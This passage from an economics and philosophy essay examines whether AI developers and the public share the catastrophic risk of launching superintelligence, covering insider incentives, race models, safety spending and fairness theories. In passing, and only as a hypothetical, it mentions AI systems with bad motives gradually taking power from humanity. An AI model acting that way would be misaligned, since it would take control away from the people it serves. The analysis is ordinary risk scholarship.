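### Häggström's objection

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who has long written about AI risk, finds Bostrom's argument reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts people's years and well-being but leaves out most of what they want. He thinks the average person would accept less than a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and that many would refuse to take the question seriously. In his view, taking a 95% chance of killing everyone to give people longer lives would be unacceptable paternalism.

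He also objects that the calculation counts only people alive today. He is one of them, yet the calculation gives no weight to his concern for later generations. Bostrom also does not discuss asking the world's population for its consent.

Bostrom says openly that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown the conclusions if anyone objected. When critics raised similar objections in the comments on LessWrong, Bostrom replied that it is useful to work out what follows from different moral positions. Some of his earlier papers did this from a viewpoint that gave great weight to future people. One critic answered that the new paper often states its conclusions without saying that they depend on the moral position it assumes, for example when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy.

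Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about the average person, and people's answers to such an unfamiliar question might not be stable. But Barnett, who defends faster AI development, also rejects very high risks. He expects AI to be good overall for the people alive when it arrives, yet he writes that he probably wouldn't raise the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points to cure ageing. This is partly because he gives some weight to the long-run future. Under Bostrom's simplest model, that trade would easily be worthwhile if the cure gave people 1,400 years.

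Even if Häggström is right about what people want, the overlap between those who gain and those at risk could still be large. Suppose that everyone, including every AI developer, would refuse a risk above 1%. That threshold is much lower than Bostrom's, but a well-informed developer would want to wait as much as anyone else.

The overlap would be smaller if insiders wanted something from the launch that outsiders couldn't share. A nurse in Lisbon could share the new medicine with the directors of an AI company, but not their place in history. Häggström suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is driven more by glory and ambition than by money. That is a guess about one man's motives, but Bostrom leaves out this kind of gain.

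### Who has benefited so far

The case for overlap depends on the gains from AI spreading about as widely as the danger. History gives some reason to expect this. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copy a new product, its price falls, and customers get most of the value. This is strong evidence that Shrader-Frechette's claim that industry gets most of the benefits does not hold for innovation in general.

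AI companies might keep a larger share, because very few organizations can afford to train the most capable systems. But Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, and such close competition tends to push prices down. The first company to reach superintelligence might gain a lasting advantage, and then an average from earlier technologies would be a poor guide.

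Even a small share of the value from AI can make a few people very rich. Suppose a release creates $100 billion of value and the company keeps 2.2% of it. If 2,000 insiders divide that $2.2 billion equally, they get $1.1 million each. If the other $97.8 billion spreads evenly over eight billion people, they get about $12 each. The public receives nearly all of the gain, but each insider gets about 90,000 times as much as each outsider. Both sides of the dispute could cite these figures, one using the totals and the other using the amounts per person.

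The evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, is more direct. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give it up for a month. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), they estimated from the answers that US consumers got about $97 billion of value from it in 2024 beyond what they paid. The leading companies earned about $7 billion in US revenue from it that year. Users therefore gained nearly $14 for every dollar of revenue, and the companies' profits were smaller than their revenue. Answers to hypothetical questions about money are imprecise, but even if users overstated the value fivefold, they still gained more than the companies earned.

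These estimates are about people who use AI. In October 2025, OpenAI said that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, were using its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week. Even if three times as many people now use some such system each week, most people don't. They can still benefit if their doctor, bank or supplier uses AI, but Collis and Brynjolfsson's figure doesn't measure these indirect gains, and Nordhaus's is an average over past innovations in one rich country. The claim that people who don't use AI share the gains is still mostly a prediction, whereas a common-fate catastrophe would kill them along with the developers.

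Many Americans don't expect to benefit from AI even though it is widely available to them. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Pew Research Center in April 2025, compares survey answers from US adults with those from people who work on or study AI. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit and 43% expected harm.

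These are expectations, and people can be wrong about a new technology, especially when it benefits them indirectly. The interviews also took place in 2024, before much more capable systems came out. The experts may have understood the technology better, or they may have been thinking of their own careers. Either way, the public wasn't judging the gamble Bostrom describes. Someone might expect AI to take her job and still want the cure for ageing, or enjoy using a chatbot but refuse any risk of extinction to get a better one.

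That last possibility points to a weakness in using today's benefits to justify the next release. If the nurse's current model saves her an hour a week and a more dangerous one would save her 70 minutes, the new release offers her only ten more minutes a week in return for the added danger, since she would keep the first hour even if the company held the new model back. She would have much more reason to accept the danger if the new model could cure her father's dementia, as Bostrom hopes a superintelligence could.

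## Does sharing the danger give developers the right incentives?

In a common-fate catastrophe, the directors of an AI company would die along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful. But the risk they will accept also depends on how much they would gain from a successful release. A director who expects to make a fortune may accept a chance of death that someone with little to gain would refuse.

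### Shares of the gain and the loss

Suppose again that a release brings a total benefit of B if it turns out safe and a total loss of H if it causes a catastrophe. One person receives a share a of the benefit and would suffer a share b of the loss. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the release is worth

(1 − p)aB − pbH

to that person, who should therefore want it when

p < aB/(aB + bH).

If a and b are equal, they cancel out, and the person's risk threshold is B/(B + H), the same as for everyone together. If a is larger than b, the person will accept too much risk. Someone who both gains from AI and bears its risks can therefore still have the wrong incentives, because those incentives depend on the ratio of their gain to their loss, aB/bH.

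An average person might gain $10,000 from a release and value what they would lose in a catastrophe at $1 million. The release is then worth the risk to them if the chance of catastrophe is below $10,000/$1,010,000, or just under 1%. An insider might gain $1 billion and value the loss at $100 million, which raises the threshold to $1 billion/$1.1 billion, or about 91%. The insider's threshold is higher because their gain is 100,000 times the average person's, while their loss is only 100 times as large.

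This problem can remain even if the public gets nearly all of the benefit. Suppose the world consists of eight billion average people and 1,000 insiders of this kind. The insiders gain $1 trillion in total and everyone else gains $80 trillion, almost 99% of the benefit. Everyone together should accept a risk of at most about 1%, but the 1,000 people with a say in the decision would each accept 91%. Nordhaus's 2% figure is therefore weak evidence about innovators' incentives.

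Under the formula, a person can also be too cautious. Someone who expects only $1,000 from the release and values the loss at $1 million would refuse any risk above 0.1%, a tenth of the highest risk worth taking for everyone combined. A safety official who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a new medicine might be in a similar position, and would tend to raise false alarms.

### Money values of life

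These examples put a price on a person's life. Economists usually calculate such prices from small risks, and the results are unreliable for large ones. If people will pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is $10 million. It doesn't follow that they could pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of death, or that they would agree to die for $10 million.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, runs into this difficulty in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. A rough version of his model, accurate only for small amounts, gives an ideal level of spending on AI safety of 40% of GDP. The full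 version gives 15.8%, because people miss each further dollar more as they give up more of their income, and each further dollar buys less safety.

A billion dollars may also be worth much less than its face value to someone who is already rich. If it gave the insider in the example no more satisfaction than an extra $50 million would, the threshold would fall from 91% to 33%. It would fall to the average person's 1% only if the billion gave the insider no more satisfaction than an extra $1 million would.

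In a 2024 thought experiment, Jones shows that the risk people should accept from AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, the limit drops to 2% or less. In slides for a 2025 talk, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people. He also finds that even cautious people would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra goods.

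The 91% is not a forecast of what any real director would accept, because some directors may have more money than they can use and others may want glory as well as profit.

### When users harm one another

Everyone can end up worse off even if they all have the same gain-to-loss ratio. Suppose one million people can each use an AI service in a way that earns them $100 but does $500 of harm, spread evenly over all one million. Each user bears only $500/1,000,000, or a twentieth of a cent, of the harm from their own use, so using the service is worthwhile for them whatever the others do. If they all use it, each one gains $100 but suffers $500 of harm, a net loss of $400.

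The same people gain and lose here, and they share both the gains and the harm equally. But the person who decides on each use gets the whole gain from it and only a millionth of the harm, so in the share formula a is 1 and b is 0.000001. If there were only four users, each would bear $125 of the harm from their own use and would have good reason to stop. A million users need an agreement, a ban or a charge to stop them, even though they would all be better off if nobody used the service.

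Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, in which herders each keep adding cows to a shared pasture until the grass is gone. The essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by an economist who usually defends free markets, applies the same reasoning to AI. Customers of a noisy bakery may all want a quieter town, but one person's purchase hardly changes the noise, so each buys the cheapest bread. An AI researcher who fears the technology can reason that if she resigns, the company will hire someone almost as good. The essay argues that markets could keep pushing towards a dangerous AI even if everyone involved recognized the danger and would pay a good deal to reduce it.

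Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, gives a similar example in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). A client who needs legal help can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client believes that such AI systems have bad motives and are gradually taking resources and power away from humanity. She cares about this, but her one case adds very little to the problem, and she isn't willing to pay an extra $9,900 to avoid that.

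In Grace's second example, the person has much more influence. He must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call off the project, and he thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. He values humanity's future a lot, but not ten times as much as his career. Even if he did value it ten times as much, he would accept a risk of up to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, so he would deploy the model. He would refuse a 1% risk only if he valued humanity's future more than 99 times as much as his career. Grace adds that he has even less reason to stop if he expects somebody else to deploy a similar model.

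### Would people avoid a dangerous technology?

One reason to doubt these pessimistic conclusions is that people don't like using things that might kill them. People would stop flying if the danger of a crash outweighed the value of the trip, so those who fly are probably better off on average. A technology whose failures mainly hurt its own users is therefore unlikely to make the world much worse, and the more dangerous it is, the fewer people will want to build or use it. Its makers also have a reason to fix its faults, so the danger should shrink over time unless a disaster first kills everyone who could fix them.

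On this view, an unsafe technology does great damage only in the fairly special case where it brings its users large benefits at little risk to themselves, puts other people in much more danger, and becomes safer only slowly. Nuclear weapons are a good example. A government that fears invasion will accept unusual risks to have them, most of the danger falls on other countries, and better engineering can't do much about leaders who misjudge an enemy's intentions. Ordinary commercial AI, which many people use for many small tasks, seems less likely to meet these conditions.

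Competition can make people accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, and its officials knowingly weighed the risk of accidents against military readiness. One of these bombers crashed in Greenland in 1968, though without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governs Greenland, had declared a nuclear-free zone but couldn't enforce it. The United States eventually relied on missiles and submarines instead, so the incentive to reduce the danger did work, but slowly and with little Danish influence.

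The comparison with planes also fails for a worldwide catastrophe. People can avoid the risk of dying as a passenger in a plane crash by not flying, but giving up AI leaves them just as exposed to a catastrophe. The nurse has a reason to avoid a model that gives her bad advice about drugs. She has almost no selfish reason to avoid one that might help cause a worldwide catastrophe, because her subscription has so little effect on whether it happens.

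One reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* objected in the comments that a company's directors can protect themselves by holding back their system if no other system could cause the catastrophe. A worker who fears for his life may gain nothing by resigning, but the head of an AI company controls its resources and could stop spending them on more capable systems. This is a good objection if the company has no close rivals, but otherwise holding back may only change which company causes the catastrophe.

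### A race in which every team would suffer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

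All teams share the danger equally, since each gets 0 in a disaster no matter who caused it. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If both choose full safety, there is no disaster and each has a 50% chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60%. Its expected payoff rises to about 0.54, even though its AI would now fail one time in ten. The other team has the same incentive, and they keep cutting safety until both reach 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it was when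 both chose full safety.

The general result takes a few steps. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The benefit and the cost of the cut balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

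| Number of teams | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster by cutting its own safety precautions. A larger μ lowers the risk because skill then matters more than cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

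In this model, fear of disaster is enough to keep two moderately hostile teams safe but not five. The case for overlap therefore depends partly on how much AI developers mind losing to each other. They mind less if they expect to share in the growth and new medicines that a rival's AI would bring, and if they are ordinary executives who want profits more than power. They mind more if being a few months behind means selling at a loss while the leader makes large profits, or if they distrust their rivals. Elon Musk, for example, helped found OpenAI partly because he feared what Google's leaders would do with a very powerful AI.

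Jones also thinks the companies are in this kind of trap. Gilson (2026) reports that he calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by acting selfishly but both would do better by cooperating. Each company reasons that it should stay in the race because slowing down wouldn't prevent whatever is coming and it may be safer than its rivals. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that people in the industry also say the race may be incompatible with safety.

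Companies' lobbying is a partial test of these claims. If companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, we would expect them to support rules that bind all of them, while moving as fast as they can until the rules take effect. Until recently there was little sign of such lobbying, which supported the view that developers mostly didn't want to slow down, but now there is some. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, discusses several proposals to pace the development of advanced AI, including one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic to spend the extra time on safety research. This is only moderate evidence that developers are trapped in this way, because a leading company might also support limits on everyone to protect its lead.

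The race model shows that a group of developers can take risks that every one of them would rather avoid, even if all of them would die in the disaster. It doesn't prove that AI is developing too fast overall. Export controls, tariffs and regulation all slow AI down, and a politician can get the credit for a restriction while people everywhere wait longer for AI's benefits. The model leaves out these pressures and any chance for the teams to negotiate.

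### Selfish reasons not to wait

A government or company may also be in a hurry because it faces other dangers. Suppose that each year of waiting brings a chance r of destruction by something else, such as a nuclear war, that superintelligence could prevent. Waiting also allows safety research to remove a fraction d of the risk that the launch itself will be fatal. If that risk is now q, another year of waiting adds about dq to the chance of a good outcome and takes away about r(1 − q). It is worth waiting until

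q = r/(r + d).

Suppose that d is 10% a year. If the aim is for humanity to survive, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1%. If a government cares only about its own survival and sees a 1% chance each year that a war will destroy it, it would launch at a risk of about 9%, even though its leaders would die in a failed launch like everyone else.

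An ordinary person who cares only about staying alive would accept still more risk. In Bostrom's figures, about 2.5% of people die each year, so such a person would accept a risk of up to about 20%, close to the 19% in his own model. But that applies to the nurse as much as to the directors, so it doesn't give insiders and outsiders different incentives. Their incentives differ when insiders have more to lose by waiting, as a government does if it fears a rival, or a company if it fears bankruptcy.

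Better safety methods can then backfire. If a new method cuts the risk from 15% to 8%, the government in the example will stop waiting and launch. That could be worse for humanity than having no new method, if more careful people would otherwise have had time to take charge and bring the risk down to 1%.

### What a selfish population would pay for safety

People who cared only about themselves would still want to spend a lot on AI safety if they could decide together. In the main case of Jones's model, there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

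The best amount to spend is smaller if the risk is lower or spending is less effective. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP, and at 0.1% it is zero. If the risk is 1% but spending can remove only a fifth of it, the best amount is 5.9%. Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of a life. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the rest, it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending would have achieved too little. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

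Actual spending is far lower. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated from the main funders' databases that they gave about $111 million worldwide in 2024. Donations have since grown quickly. The funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are rough and count some money twice, but even $1.8 billion is only about 0.6% of $310 billion.

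AI companies also spend their own money on safety, but the amount is hard to estimate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July. Goldman Sachs expects AI-related investment worldwide to reach about $1 trillion in 2026. Even if 6% of all that investment went to safety, which is surely much too high, the total would be $60 billion, about a fifth of the $310 billion.

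Jones's figures show what people would want to pay for safety if they acted as one. Individually, they have little reason to pay, because safety is a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that each company or country can leave the work to others.

The directors' fear for their own lives does little to close this gap. Suppose a safety programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion to all 340 million. An AI company might have 2,000 insiders who each value their own life at $100 million, which makes the programme worth $200 million to them in total. Although they are fully exposed to the danger and value their lives ten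 times as highly as other people do, they would pay less than a ten-thousandth of what the programme is worth to the country.

By the same arithmetic, a large country has a much better incentive than a company. Blomquist and colleagues describe what economists call a privileged group, whose members have enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good even if nobody else contributes. The United States could be one. If spending $310 billion a year for ten years lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the country would spend $3.1 trillion for a benefit of $3.4 trillion to its own citizens, and the fisherman in Ghana would be safer too. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that powerful countries acting separately could provoke each other into racing.

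Nobody knows how much safety this money would buy, which is probably the weakest part of Jones's calculation. Gan models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%. Also cutting capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. These are the model's estimates, and they depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk. If they are roughly right, a company could make its AI considerably safer without falling behind in capability, though its customers would get less service.

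### When better information matters more than a tax

Barnett's suggestion that ignorance is the main problem is still largely persuasive when the people who decide have modest personal stakes. An engineer with some say over a release might gain $5 million from it and value what she would lose in a catastrophe at $50 million. She would favor the release only if she thought the risk of catastrophe was below 5/55, or about 9%. If she believes the risk is 2% and it is really 15%, convincing evidence would be enough to turn her against the release, because she doesn't want to die. If she still believed the risk was 2%, a tax would have to take about four-fifths of her gain to have the same effect.

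Evidence alone would not stop the insider with a threshold of 91%, a company that expects its rivals to take the same risk anyway, or people who will collect their gains long before the danger arrives. Stopping them would require a tax they could pay or a direct limit on releases.

The subject of the information also matters. In the race model, Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's skill. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose full safety if neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. If each team learns its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. If each learns the other's skill too, the chance is 42%, because the stronger team cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind. The teams in the model already know how dangerous their shortcuts are, so this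 result is not an argument against publishing evidence of danger. A company may make its rivals more careful by publishing how its system failed a safety test, but may make them hurry by publishing how close it is to superintelligence.

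## Is a gamble fair when everyone survives or dies together?

Even an AI company with perfect incentives, one that counted every gain and loss in the world as its own, could treat people unfairly. It would release a system whenever the total benefit outweighed the total danger, whether or not the people in danger were the people who benefited. Many philosophers think a decision-maker should care whether they are the same people. If these philosophers are right, a gamble in which everybody lives or dies together has an advantage over most risks, because no survivor profits from anybody else's death.

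### Trade-offs within one life and between lives

People often accept pain now for a larger benefit later, as when they go to the dentist. The philosopher Robert Nozick uses this example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but argues that the same reasoning doesn't justify making some people worse off so that others gain more. He points out that a society is made up of different people, so those who are harmed don't receive the benefit. John Rawls had made a similar objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total welfare. He thought they took a way of choosing that suits one person and applied it to a whole society. Philosophers call the idea behind both objections the separateness of persons.

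Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. Only one repairman can fix it, and he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion if he goes in. The alternative is to let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Letting it out would kill ten people on average and sending the repairman would kill 0.9, so a manager who counts only expected deaths will send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one man.

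Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, describes people as strict boundaries against one another, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one person for another, or even for many others. But he holds that everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that carry some risk for others, because a complete ban would leave nobody free to do much.

A launch that raises average life expectancy can still involve the same kind of sacrifice. Bostrom's simplest model gives everyone 1,400 years after a successful launch. Suppose instead that only one person in ten got those years and the others kept the 40 they have now. The average after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years. Launching would then raise the world's average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/176, or about 77%, but nine people in ten would bear that risk without gaining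 any years. In the LessWrong comments on Bostrom's paper, one reader asked whether the risk would still be worth taking if only billionaires got the longer lives.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery is much more convincing if everyone gets the longer life. Each person then risks their own 40 years for their own 1,400 and, as with heart surgery, nobody loses so that someone else can gain. Judged only by how gains and losses are distributed, an operation on eight billion patients is as easy to justify as an operation on one, provided it is worthwhile for each of them. Another reader correctly objected that an operation endangers only the people who decide to have it, but that objection is about consent.

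### Risks that people impose on each other

Most activities endanger strangers who get little in return. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), an influential paper by the legal scholar George Fletcher, argues that whether injured people should get compensation depends on whether the two sides exposed each other to similar risks. Two pilots flying in the same area each put the other in danger of a collision, so the risks are reciprocal. A pilot flying over a house endangers the people inside, who do nothing comparable to him. In Fletcher's view, they should get compensation if the plane falls on the house, even if the pilot flew carefully.

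The pilot would probably die in that crash too, but this makes no difference to Fletcher's test, which compares the risks that people impose on each other. The family in the house didn't endanger the pilot. An AI developer is in the pilot's position. Its directors are also exposed to a worldwide catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful, but the fisherman in Ghana didn't impose that risk on them, so the danger isn't reciprocal.

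Two AI companies racing each other are more like the two pilots. Neither could complain much about the other's recklessness if it was taking the same risks itself. The million people in the earlier example, who each profit from an AI service that slightly harms all the others, also impose reciprocal risks. Each ends up $400 worse off, so a risk can be fair between people and still bad for all of them.

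Fletcher's test allows people to impose a risk on others who impose no such risk in return, but requires them to compensate for the damage. That is a reasonable rule for planes, but it is useless after an extinction because nobody would be left to pay or be compensated.

### A fair share of the advantages

Hansson's standard is easier for AI developers to meet, because it lets them give people something other than a matching risk in return. He presumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and tests a series of rules to find what could override this right.

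In ordinary risk-benefit analysis, a risk is acceptable if the benefit outweighs it, whoever receives that benefit. This would allow the manager to send in the repairman. Hansson then considers requiring that the benefit go to the person at risk. That rule would stop almost all traffic, so he allows people to exchange risks, as drivers do.

But people also benefit from exchanging different risks. Suppose a factory pollutes a woman's neighbourhood to make a product she never buys. Another factory, far away, makes something she does use, and one of its neighbours buys the first factory's product but not the second's. Each benefits from the other's exposure. Hansson widens the rule to cover any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He adds that the system must be equitable, because otherwise a lower class could do all the dangerous work for almost no reward.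 Under the final rule, anyone who wants to put this woman at risk has to justify exposing her in particular, not just show that the risk is worthwhile for society.

On Bostrom's assumptions, launching superintelligence could easily be to everyone's advantage. If the launch had a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gave everyone 1,400 years, the fisherman's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,260. The launch would satisfy even the rule that Hansson rejected as too strict, that a risk must bring a greater benefit to the person exposed to it.

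It is harder to say whether the arrangement would be equitable. The directors might get the same 1,400 years and a fortune as well. If the medicine makes up nearly all of a successful launch's value to each person, the directors and the fisherman get nearly equal shares, and the fortune is a minor unfairness. The unfairness is much greater if the medicine reaches the fisherman late or at a high price. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't say how equal the shares must be.

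Today's AI systems are further from meeting the condition. A release that offers the fisherman only slightly cheaper fuel may not be worth the danger to him. Hansson's condition protects him only if it applies to AI development separately, and preferably to each major release. Otherwise, a developer could justify almost any release by saying that AI is part of modern technology, which also gives the fisherman vaccines and mobile phones. Suppose modern technology is worth 100 units to him, and a new AI release does him 5 units of expected harm and brings him nothing. He is still 95 units better off than without modern technology, so the developer could defend this release and many more like it. Hansson warns in another context that the way people group decisions can strongly influence what they decide.

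### Judging a risk before and after the outcome

People can judge the fairness of a gamble ex ante, by everyone's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by how each person fares. Suppose a disease would kill 1,000 people in a city of a million, and a vaccine would prevent all these deaths but kill ten people through side effects. Nobody can predict who they would be. Vaccinating the whole city cuts each person's chance of dying from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, so everyone is better off ex ante. Ex post, ten people die so that about 1,000 others can live, and nearly all of the ten would have survived without the vaccine.

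This choice matters especially to contractualists, who think an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. To respect the separateness of persons, they compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends an ex ante version of the view, in which people's objections depend on their prospects. Everyone in the city has better prospects with the vaccine, so nobody can reasonably object to it. The ten people who die are unlucky, but the city hasn't wronged them. By the same argument, an AI release that improved everyone's prospects would wrong nobody.

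It is difficult for a release to improve everyone's prospects, because people have different amounts to gain and lose. Suppose a successful release would add 20 years to each person's life. By the threshold formula, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 20/30, or about 67%. Someone with 40 years left should accept up to 20/60, or about 33%, and someone with 60 years left up to 20/80, or 25%. A release with a 30% risk would improve the average person's prospects but not a young person's.

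Under the ex ante argument, the highest acceptable risk therefore depends on whoever has the least to gain relative to what they could lose. Someone who would gain nothing could object to any risk. Another of Bostrom's readers pointed out that many religious and conservative people dislike the idea of biological immortality. Unless a launch would benefit them in some other way, it would make their prospects worse, and the claim that it wrongs nobody would be false.

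James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents the choice between the two viewpoints as a dilemma. If contractualists let people object on the basis of what actually happens to them, most public policy becomes hard to justify, since almost any large building project or transport system will eventually kill someone. If contractualists consider only each person's prospects, it is unclear how their view differs from adding up costs and benefits, because a tiny chance of death is a weak objection that a modest benefit to each person can outweigh, even if the policy is sure to kill hundreds.

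*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view fails to explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should get compensation. If the city didn't wrong the ten people who died from the vaccine, it is unclear what it owes their families, yet most people would think it owes them something.

A person's real prospects can also be unclear. Steigleder discusses an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about workers who breathe a toxin that gives a quarter of them a severe lung disease. If the toxin harms only people with a certain constitution, some workers were always going to fall ill and the others were always going to stay well, so the 25% describes the group rather than any one worker. Perry concludes that a risk isn't itself a harm. His example also makes the ex ante view harder to accept, because someone with a good enough medical test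 could identify the future victims and object on their behalf.

Most of these difficulties shrink in a common-fate catastrophe. The vaccine has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing any particular person, but an over 99.99% chance of killing at least one person in the city. Someone who judges ex ante will emphasize the tiny chance, and someone who judges ex post will emphasize the near certainty. But if an AI release has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person has a 1% chance of dying, and the chance that anyone dies is also 1%, so these two people have much less to disagree about.

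Better information wouldn't separate the victims from the beneficiaries either. Someone who knew in advance how the launch would end would foresee the same fate for the nurse in Lisbon, the fisherman and the directors. The families of the ten vaccine victims can say that the city sacrificed those ten people to keep everyone else safe. That complaint would be false of an extinction, because there would be no survivors who had benefited from the deaths.

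The ex post objection is weaker when everyone dies together, but it doesn't disappear. Everyone would still have lost the rest of their lives. If the developers could have made the system much safer by waiting a year, they would have wronged all their victims, even though the deaths were equally distributed. The complaint about profiting from the dead also applies if insiders enjoy their gains for years before the catastrophe, or if some of them survive it.

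### Is it better if everyone shares the same fate?

Someone who cares about equal outcomes might go further and prefer dangers that kill everyone or no one. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people, Ana and Ben, will die. In a second case, the toss decides whether both die or neither does. Each of them has a 50% chance of dying in both cases, and on average one person dies. But only in the second case do they always end up equal. If that is the only difference between the two cases, the second is better.

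The decision analyst Ralph Keeney reached a similar conclusion from milder assumptions in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). He assumed that it is better to spread a given amount of risk more evenly, and that the value of an outcome depends only on how many people die. Suppose Ana could either do a dangerous job alone and certainly die, or share it with Ben so that each has an independent 50% chance of dying. On average one person dies either way, but most people would think it fairer to share the job.

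| Number of deaths | Ana does the job alone | Ana and Ben share it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |

Let u(n) be the value of an outcome in which n people die. If sharing is better, then

0.25u(0) + 0.5u(1) + 0.25u(2) > u(1),

which simplifies to

u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1).

A person who prefers the fairer division of risk therefore seems committed to the view that an equal chance of Ana and Ben both living or both dying is better than one certain death. By the same reasoning, a coin toss between no deaths and a hundred deaths would be better than fifty certain deaths.

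Many people reject this conclusion. They think one accident that kills a hundred people is worse than a hundred accidents that kill one each, partly because it can destroy a whole community. If Ben dies and Ana survives, she can at least look after his children. It would also be perverse to count the fact that nobody escaped an extinction as a point in its favour.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that only the number of deaths matters. Someone can want Ana and Ben to share the job because this gives Ana a fair chance of surviving, yet see nothing good in the possibility that both die, and even think two deaths are more than twice as bad as one.

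Equality of outcomes also can't be the only thing that matters. If Ana were about to die anyway, killing Ben would make them equal and help nobody. A sensible egalitarian can therefore say that a catastrophe that kills everyone avoids one kind of unfairness and still consider it the worst thing that could happen.

### The exchange over two deals

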